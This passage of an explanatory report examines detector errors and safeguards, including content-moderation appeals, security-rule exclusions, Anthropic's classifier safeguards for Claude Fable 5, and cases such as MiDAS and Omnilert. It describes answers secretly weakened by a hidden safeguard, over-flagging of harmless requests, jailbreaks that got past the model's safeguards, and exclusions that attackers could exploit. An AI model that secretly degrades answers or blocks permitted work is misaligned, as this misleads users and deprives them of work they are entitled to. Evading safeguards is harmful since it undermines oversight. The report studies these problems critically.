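Much of that percentage may reflect procedure rather than platforms' poor judgment of their own mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. It overturned 59% of the platform decisions it could review. Counting the defaults as losses for the platform raises the figure to 88%, close to Maynard's.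 The two periods overlap, so defaults probably explain much of his result too.

Defaults were most common in disputes over suspended accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such disputes. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not share user data without an agreement that protected privacy, and it has since signed one with the centre.

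The centre disagreed with platforms in 52% of nearly 600 disputes over removed content and 63% of more than 2,100 disputes over content left up. The rate was 70% for posts left up that users had reported as hate speech. These percentages are not platform error rates, because the disputes are highly selected. Three organisations that monitor hate speech brought over 1,000 of the decided disputes over content left up. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, which were mostly about posts in Slovak. This suggests that moderation works poorly in some smaller languages, but it does not show how often moderation fails.

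Outside review is also slow and may change nothing. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and its decisions are not binding. It knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had acted on its decisions for the three organisations.

### How reliable the published counts are

Nearly all these figures come from the companies whose decisions they describe. YouTube announced in 2020 that removals had more than doubled, but the published totals show a rise of 87%.

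The EU has tried to make such reports easier to check. According to the European Commission, platforms must disclose the error rates of their automated moderation, and the largest ones now use a common format. They must also send a record of each moderation decision, called a *statement of reasons*, to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in the new format with 630 million of these records from eight platforms and found problems with the data of all eight. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and half of its records then arrived at least a month after the decision. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

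The most important number for layered checking would be how many decisions software made alone. Earlier studies cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook, Instagram and X disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but did not describe the actions as fully automated in their database entries. Outsiders therefore can't be sure how many decisions a person checked before they took effect.

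Definitions also change from year to year. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* lists the corrections to YouTube's figures. In 2024 the company lowered its count of reinstated videos for one quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483, or by 15%, because of a software bug. In 2020 it removed some other kinds of appeal from its totals and revised the reinstatement data for late 2019. Corrections of this size could not explain the fourfold increase in reinstatements in 2020, but they could easily create or hide a smaller trend. YouTube's count of EU complaints is a different measure from its count of video appeals, since it reported 7 million complaints in six months and fewer than half a million video appeals in a quarter.

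### Meta's attempt to reduce wrong removals

In January 2025 Meta said it was removing too many harmless posts and estimated that one or two in ten removals might be mistakes. It raised the confidence its software needed to remove a post. It also began using language models to recheck some cases, and more often required several reviewers to agree. For less serious violations, it stopped searching automatically and relied on users to report them.

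Each of these changes should reduce false positives but can add misses. For example, requiring a second opinion to agree with the first also lowers sensitivity.

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. Bullying and harassment also increased slightly.

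Nobody outside Meta can calculate whether the fall in mistakes outweighed the rise in violent content, because that requires the number of each kind of error and an estimate of the harm each does. The fall in mistakes is a percentage change for one country, with no published total, and the rise in violent content is a share of views. The Appeals Centre's figures for the following year show that both kinds of error continued. In the cases it reviewed, it disagreed with 55% of Facebook's removals and 55% of Facebook's decisions to leave content up. For Instagram, the figures were 47% and 71%.

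Meta could at least detect the rise in missed content, because it estimates how often people see harmful posts by checking a random sample of views. Distinguishing a rate of 0.065% from 0.09% takes a sample of roughly 100,000 views each quarter, which a large company can manage. The method is far more expensive for rare misuse, as the earlier estimate for AI exchanges showed.

### Exceptions that stay in place

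Security teams face the same problem when they silence false alarms. Their software compares activity on a company's computers with *detection rules*, each describing a suspicious pattern. If a rule keeps raising alarms about something harmless, a maintainer can add an *exclusion*, which tells the software to ignore it. One rule raised an alarm whenever an important scheduled task was deleted or disabled. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program did this routinely, so the maintainer excluded all such actions by machine accounts.

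Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked these exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They wrote a program to compare successive versions of each rule. In 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

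The program was fairly accurate. One of the researchers checked a sample of additions by hand without seeing the maintainers' comments. More than a fifth were too ambiguous to classify. Of the rest, 83% were genuine, but nobody else repeated the check.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they remove the evidence that would make someone reconsider them. Staff usually review a rule after it raises an alarm, and an excluded case raises none. Most removals came within a year, which fits this explanation. But the same pattern would appear if most exclusions were correct and maintainers quickly noticed the wrong ones. The study has no data from companies using the rules, so it can't show how many real attacks the exclusions hid.

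The researchers also expected maintainers to be more careful with rules that were the only protection against a particular attack technique, but found no sign of this. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on other rules. But only eight of the 71 had been removed, so the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

The contents of the exclusions are stronger evidence of risk. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that name a file or folder just by choosing the right file name. The rules are public, so attackers can look up these names. One rule that can reveal preparations for ransomware has ignored every program in Windows' "Program Files" folders since 2022. The maintainer left a comment asking users to replace the folder with the exact programs they need, but the exclusion is still there, and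 anyone who installs the rule without reading the comment will be using it.

An exclusion that is worth adding can later become harmful. Suppose one silences 200 of the running example's false positives and hides two of its 950 hits. It saves 10,000 units on false alarms and costs 4,000 in misses, a net saving of 6,000. If the company then stops using the program that caused the false alarms, the exclusion saves nothing but still hides two real cases in every batch. Twenty such exclusions would cost 80,000 units a batch, while the staff would see only a shorter queue. The cost would be higher if attackers learned to imitate the excluded program.

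Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving each exclusion a review date, starting with the 12.3% of file exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. Checking an exclusion can take much less review per miss found than searching at random. The exclusion in the example covers 202 cases per batch when it is new, and two of them are real, compared with only about one in 20,000 in the rest of the unflagged pile. A reviewer could read all 202 in about ten hours, at a cost of 1,010 units, which is half the cost of a single miss. A team could therefore suspend each exclusion for one batch a year and send the cases it normally hides to a reviewer.

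## Measures that make a wrong flag or a miss less harmful

Reviewers and appeals correct some of a detector's errors. An organisation can also make each error less harmful, for example by asking a suspected student about an essay instead of failing it. If wrong flags do less harm, the organisation can tolerate more of them, so it can lower the threshold and miss fewer real cases with the same detector.

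### How a cheaper false positive prevents misses

Acting on a case pays when the probability that it is real exceeds

C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a gentler response cuts the cost of a false positive in the running example from 50 units to 5, the threshold falls from 2.4% to 0.25%.

The number of misses this prevents depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of real and innocent cases form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the running example's 95% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate. That setting isn't the best one at either price. The best settings give these approximate results per million cases:

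| Cost of a false positive | Threshold | False positives | Misses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4% | 2,600 | 120 | 369,000 |
| 5, threshold unchanged | 2.4% | 2,600 | 120 | 253,000 |
| 5, threshold lowered | 0.25% | 13,300 | 40 | 146,000 |

Lowering the threshold prevents two thirds of the misses, but the detector then flags five times as many innocent cases. The organisation therefore needs an accurate estimate of the harm each false positive does. If that harm were actually 20 units, the lower threshold would do about 54,000 units more harm overall than the old one.

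A gentler response also benefits the guilty. If a flagged real case still causes *R* units of harm, the threshold becomes

C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN − R)

When *R* is 200, the threshold barely changes and is 0.28%. When *R* is 1,800, the threshold returns to 2.4%, and the less harmful false positives no longer justify lowering it. The response has to be much more useful to innocent people than to attackers.

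### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic used this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically handed a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation*, which means using a model's answers to train a copy of its abilities. Selected partners could use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.

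Anthropic set its classifiers to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as much larger than in any previous launch. At first, the company blocked almost all biology requests because misuse could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Serious harm from misses and little harm from false positives are both reasons to set a low threshold.

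For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories. *Dual use* means that the same work can serve attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
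| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, apart from errors in the margin |

An honest penetration tester blocked by the classifier would call the block a false positive, but the classifier did what Anthropic intended. Any count of false positives therefore depends on whose definition is used.

When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the software runs it again on an Opus model and tells the user which model answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger another switch. A wrong flag can therefore lead to more than one weaker answer. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag.

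Developers who use the model through the API, Anthropic's interface for other companies' software, get a refusal unless they set up fallback themselves. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It charges only for blocks in biology, distillation and AI development, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, so innocent users don't pay for blocks in areas where wrong flags are more common.

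Falling back to a weaker model is less useful when that model can do the same harm. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government applied export controls to the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic then tested other models, including Opus 4.8, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

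Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which it announced on 30 June. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. The flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests were representative, *R* is close to the full cost of a miss for these requests, and the stricter classifier prevented little direct harm in exchange for its extra false positives. It may have mattered more for the dispute with the government, which lifted the controls on the day of the announcement.

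### Safeguards that users could not see

When one of Fable 5's original safeguards detected requests about developing the most advanced AI models, it weakened the answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure covers all affected requests, so it is not a false-positive rate.

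AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible, with flagged requests falling back to Opus 4.8.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so developers need time to make it robust. According to Anthropic, a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which allowed it to ship quickly with few false positives. The company called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

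The choice traded the number of false positives against the harm each one did. Users who know that a weaker model answered can rephrase the question or use another service, but users who unknowingly get a deliberately poor answer may build on it and blame their own work for the result. If the hidden safeguard made a fifth as many errors but each did ten times the damage, it would cause twice as much harm overall. Users also can't report errors they don't notice, so Anthropic would have found it harder to identify and fix them.

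Goldman reports that Anthropic warned there would be more false positives while it refined the visible version. Disclosure can therefore be the better policy even when it increases the number of errors.

### What fallback costs users

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several organisations that measured Fable 5 before the June suspension. The testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the requests that Fable 5 refused and once counting each refusal as a failure.

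| Test | Opus answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (a broad set of work tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

The classifiers hardly affected the broad test but blocked more than a third of the science questions. Those questions come from an exam, so most of these flags were probably false positives in the ordinary sense, even if Anthropic meant to block the subject.

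The GPQA figures also indicate how much fallback reduces the harm of a wrong flag. Even if Fable 5 would have answered every question correctly without safeguards, refusals would have lowered its score by at most 44.4 percentage points. Opus recovered 37.6 of those points, or at least 85% of the loss. GPQA is a favourable case, however, because Opus does very well on it. A scientist who needs Fable 5 for work that Opus can't do benefits much less from the fallback.

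Results on Agents' Last Exam, a test with long tasks, are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of those same tasks. On tasks where Fable 5's safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The 5.2-point gap between Fable 5's solo tasks and the diverted ones does not isolate the effect of diversion, because the classifiers chose which tasks to divert, including many in science, and those tasks may be harder or easier than the rest. Opus 4.8 also took over some tasks after Fable 5 had done part of the work.

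The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which would give a combined pass rate of about 21% instead of the published 22.0%.

A fairer comparison runs the same tasks on the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, includes one for the next version of the model. Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, and Opus 4.8 completed any cybersecurity tasks that Fable's safeguards diverted. The five-point difference is therefore a more direct estimate of the performance lost to the safeguards even with fallback, although some of it could be chance.

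Scores that combine two models' answers can also hide this harm from buyers. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 diverted about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index to Opus, and it included Opus's answers in the total. That total reflects what an average user would receive, which is quite different from what a biologist would receive.

### Gains from a better classifier

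On 7 August, Anthropic announced a change to its classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Over several weeks, the company had consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier with new data it had produced. Users could then ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about professional research in areas such as virology and drug design still fell back, now to the newer Opus 5.

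Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better discrimination. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold could also remove 85% of the 13,300 false positives, but misses would rise from 40 to about 137. Discrimination probably did improve, given Anthropic's account of the retraining, but Anthropic also describes a smaller safety margin.

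Anthropic also defined the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it covered all biology-related fallbacks, some of which may have been correct. In September, it covered harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second definition is closer to a false-positive rate, but it leaves out researchers, whose work is the hardest to distinguish from misuse.

Anthropic considered it worthwhile to reduce wrong flags even with fallback in place, which is evidence against relying on fallback alone. Presumably many users needed the stronger model. Reducing the number of wrong flags matters less when each one does little harm. In the running example, cutting false positives by 85% prevents about 425,000 units of harm if each causes 50 units, but about 42,000 if each causes 5.

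Fallback allowed an earlier release. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The earlier release was valuable to users outside biology, but biologists gained little from it.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, triggers about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Allowing a whole type of request reduces flags without making the classifier better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

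Anthropic also adjusts the rules to the harm each model could do. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so its dual-use biology requests fall back to Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Opus 5 combines this policy with a cascade like the one in Constitutional Classifiers++.

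### Verified access for professionals

Fallback offers little to a virologist whose ordinary work looks dangerous. A verified-access programme checks who users are and relaxes the safeguards for those it verifies. Careful checks should lower the base rate of misuse among verified users. Suppose one request in 1,000 from unknown users is misuse, and a particular request from one of them has a 5% chance of being misuse. If vetting lowers the base rate to one in 100,000, the same request from a verified user has a chance of about 0.05%. If a false positive counts as 5 units of harm, the detector should flag the request from the unknown user and let it pass from the verified one. False positives also do more harm to professionals, which raises the threshold for flagging their requests.

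An earlier Anthropic safeguards report describes how the company manually vetted users it exempted from its classifiers, checking whether their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected their information. Anthropic's newer Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and development, while the other safeguards remain. By September 2026, the program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government.

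For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since 6 October:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids and payment systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
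| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants for the higher levels must provide evidence such as testing accreditations and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and other harmful activities at every level. It warns that its classifiers may wrongly block approved users.

OpenAI has trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology. It concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". The biology programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A student or a scientist at a small laboratory may have an equally good reason to ask the same questions but no way to qualify.

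Vetting can also make mistakes, rejecting legitimate users or approving dangerous ones. Credentials show that somebody can do the work and has an employer, but they are weaker evidence of good intentions. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic suspected researchers of potentially dangerous work. One user, at a military research institute, wanted help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such a person might pass a check of professional standing.

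There seem to be no published figures on how many legitimate applicants these programmes reject, how often verified users misuse them, or how much useful work the programmes make possible. The speed of decisions is also uncertain, because the times in the table are targets and Anthropic says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews.

### Limiting the harm of a miss

Several rules in the cyber programme limit the damage when vetting fails. The caps on users reduce the number of people who could abuse an approved account. Until 15 December 2026, organisations at the Defense level may use API keys, the passwords that connect their software to the model, only if the keys expire within seven days. A stolen key would therefore stop working within a week, even if nobody noticed the theft.

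Usage limits work best against attackers who need many answers. Suppose someone needs 20 successful answers and the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt. On average, they would need 400 attempts and set off 380 flags. A limit of 100 requests a day would spread this over four days and give staff time to notice. But if the attacker finds a wording that always passes, they need only 20 attempts and never reach the limit. Attackers can also divide the work between accounts, and Anthropic says distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake ones.

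A delay before an irreversible step allows time for more evidence to arrive. A bank can hold a large first payment to a new recipient for a day, and a company can make an AI agent wait before it deletes a database. Delaying every case is too expensive. In the running example, a delay that costs 0.1 units per case would cost 98,906 units across the 989,060 unflagged cases, almost as much as all 50 misses together. If 1% of those cases involved an irreversible step and accounted for half of the misses, delaying only them would cost about 990 units, which preventing just one of those 25 misses would more than cover.

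Retrospective analysis looks for misuse after the model has answered. It can compare requests over weeks, whereas a classifier usually has to decide within seconds. Although it can't undo an answer already given, it can prevent later ones. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked researchers whose use could support biological weapons development. According to Leong, the company banned some accounts and restricted suspicious ones to older, less capable models. If the suspicion is wrong, a restriction harms the user less than a ban would.

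The cases also show how people get around such measures. After Claude refused the chikungunya request, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location. In response, Anthropic blocked regional proxy networks. The five discovered cases show that monitoring can find some cases, but they don't show how much it missed or how much help the researchers had already received.

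Monitoring also burdens innocent users, because the company must keep their data. Anthropic initially required all Fable 5 users to let it store their data for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, refused to run its verified evaluation on those terms. Anthropic has since announced a system in which business customers keep the data in storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves.

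Scoring safeguard failures by severity helps a company decide how urgently to respond and concentrates effort on the most harmful misses. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale that scores *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have scored highly in 2021, before the flaw was known, but would score zero today because every scanner can find the flaw.

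### Alternatives to AI-text verdicts in schools

Schools can reduce the harm of false positives without access to the detector's settings. If a college screens 10,000 honest essays with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them, 100 innocent students will come under suspicion. Failing them could damage their education. If teachers instead spent ten minutes talking to each student about the essay, it would take about 17 hours in total, and most students could show they understood what they had written.

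However, a teacher who knows that software flagged an essay may hear ordinary hesitation as guilt, much as exam proctors upheld fake flags on innocent people. To avoid this, the college could also call in 100 randomly chosen students and not tell the examiners which essays the software had flagged. This would take another 17 hours, but being called to a conversation would no longer amount to an accusation.

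Many word processors save a draft history, which a student can use to show notes, deletions and rewritten paragraphs. A teacher can ask everyone for this record from the start and need not use a detector. But a student can also produce a draft history by typing out a chatbot's answer by hand, and an honest student may have written on paper or lost the file, so a missing history should lead to questions instead of a penalty.

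Even readers who are good at recognising AI text can't tell from a finished essay whether a student used a chatbot for ideas, grammar or the whole argument. An oral check tests more directly whether the student has learned the material, which is what the school wants to know. It can still give the wrong result, because a nervous student may explain their own work badly, and a confident student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully may explain it well. There seem to be no randomised comparisons of how often each error happens, or of whether oral checks and draft histories lead to fewer wrongful penalties than detector verdicts do.

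## Cases where the second check failed or was missing

It is hard to tell from averages how a particular wrong flag gets past the people whose job is to catch it. Court files, official investigations and news reports let readers follow single cases from the detector's output to the harm.

### Fraud findings without a reviewer

In October 2013 Michigan switched on MiDAS, a computer system for handling unemployment claims. According to a federal court ruling, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (on Justia), the software could by itself flag a claim for suspected fraud, send the claimant a questionnaire, decide whether there had been fraud, send out the decision and start collecting money. Staff could take over any of these steps except the questionnaire, but in about 40,000 cases the software made the decision.

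Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, used fixed rules to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. According to the appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw), failing to return a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, and so did certain multiple-choice answers. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. After that, the state could refuse new benefits, garnish wages or take tax refunds. The people who sued faced such penalties months or years later.

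An unreturned questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud. Government Technology reports that the system worked through cases going back to 2007, so some claimants had probably moved. If honest and dishonest people leave such letters unanswered equally often, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of fraud. The right to appeal was little help to claimants who had moved, because the notice of the decision could easily go to the same old address.

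Michigan stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The final results appear in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017):

| | Decided by computer alone | Flagged by computer, then passed to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
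| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The often-quoted 93% figure for the computer-only cases comes from an earlier review of some of them, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

These figures don't establish that investigators halved the error rate, because cases were not assigned to them at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so the table leaves out investigators' successes in dismissing false flags. It also omits 4,955 cases that the appeals process had already resolved.

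The reasons for the reversals also complicate the comparison. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5%, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). In 72% of these reversals, the original finding depended on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $3,900 in a 13-week quarter, all of it in the last month, would appear to have earned $300 every week, including weeks when they had no job and correctly claimed benefits. An investigator who followed the agency's practice would have repeated this error.

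The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Michigan then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do. Some of the reversed cases may therefore have been real fraud that the state could no longer prove. Without the reversals of findings based on averaged wages, the rate in this group would have been about 13%. The agency gave no similar breakdown for the computer-only cases, so the 85% can't be adjusted in the same way.

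The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The software may therefore have been reasonably good at finding overpayments, but fraud also requires intent, which a person who reads the claimant's explanation can judge much better than a rule about unreturned forms can. By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

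### A witness who checked the same picture

Detroit's police carried out a second check before they arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had wrongly returned his driver's licence photo as a likely match for the thief in the shop's security video (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Kashmir Hill described what happened next in a New York Times article, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). The document with the match warned that it was only a lead, not grounds for an arrest. The police put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She picked him out, but she had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

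A line-up can be useful evidence if the police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to their looks. Suppose a witness views a line-up of six and always picks the face most like the thief's. She will pick a guilty suspect every time and an innocent one about one time in six, so her pick has a likelihood ratio of 6. But face recognition finds the suspect by searching a large database for people who look like the thief. An innocent person it returns will probably be the best likeness in the line-up, so the witness will nearly always pick that person too. The likelihood ratio falls towards 1, and the line-up adds almost nothing to the software's match.

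The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, made this argument when it asked the state's police not to count a line-up as independent evidence after a face search. The argument also fits the face-matching experiment described earlier, in which volunteers were worst at rejecting the false matches that the software scored highest.

In June 2024, Detroit settled with Williams, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules for its police. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before holding a line-up, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The police must also audit all cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and a court can enforce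 the agreement for four years.

The rule about line-ups is the most useful part because it requires a different kind of evidence before anyone compares more faces. A phone record or a receipt could show that Williams was somewhere else, however much he resembled the thief. By contrast, the police told Michigan Public in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that after the arrest they had introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. Extra approvals can catch carelessness, but three officers who look at the same two faces may all make the same mistake.

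Officers can still use a match as a starting point. In *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, an ACLU lawyer told ABC News that officers can follow up a lead with "old-fashioned police work". This work takes police time on every match, including correct ones, and officers will sometimes fail to find other evidence against a guilty person. Neither the settlement's terms nor the news reports include an estimate of how often that happens.

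### An alert that staff had already cancelled

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student waiting with friends for a ride after football practice. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) cites a lawsuit's claim that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert and forwarded it.

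The later steps come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
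| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet.

The state's inspector general for education investigated why the cancellation had no effect. The Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Anyone doing this on a phone could easily miss the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

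The rules gave the decision to the safety office, and other staff were meant to use the alert only for information. But the software sent it to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, before anyone in the safety office had reviewed it. Any recipient could set off an armed response by misreading the message. The county had intended to require both the software and the reviewers to see a threat, but the early alerts made it possible for police to respond without the reviewers' agreement.

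When many people receive each alert, even a very small chance that any one of them misses a cancellation adds up. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county has 12 false positives a day, or more than 4,000 a year. If 15 people received each one, there would be over 60,000 chances a year for someone to miss a cancellation. The annual training the schools promised might make each mistake less likely. Sending alerts to the safety office first would remove most of those chances, but principals would learn of a real gun about two minutes later. A simpler change would be to replace the original image with the word "cancelled" instead of sending another message.

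The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year. Four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general says she hadn't noticed it. No court has yet decided which account is correct.

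The lawsuit also claims that over 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews explains that the inspector general's findings are narrower. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools required a call to the police. Out of 1,000 initial flags, 40 would reach the schools and fewer than one would lead to a call. Some of the forwarded alerts that didn't require a call involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Such low precision is normal when searching for something so rare.

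Omnilert also faces a lawsuit in which a student wounded in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school alleges that the system was running but did not detect the gunman's pistol.

### A medical photo without the message to the doctor

A careful reviewer can also lack a fact needed to judge a case correctly. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse. Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022.

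This software could flag new images, unlike Apple's proposed system, which compared photos with known ones. New images are harder to judge because the same picture can be a crime or a medical record, depending on why somebody took it. A Google employee reviewed the photos before the company reported the father to the authorities. Google told Hill that paediatricians had trained its reviewers, but that the reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in these pictures. They apparently didn't know about the nurse's request.

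Google closed the father's account, and he lost his email, contacts, photos and phone number. He appealed and explained the medical problem, but the company refused to restore the account. The police obtained his data with search warrants and concluded that no crime had occurred. Closing the account had made the flag harder for them to check, because the investigator tried to contact him but his phone number and email address no longer worked.

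Google stood by its decision even after the police cleared the father. It said it had also found a troubling video in his account, which showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father thought this must have been a private family moment. Hill found a second father, in Texas, with a very similar story.

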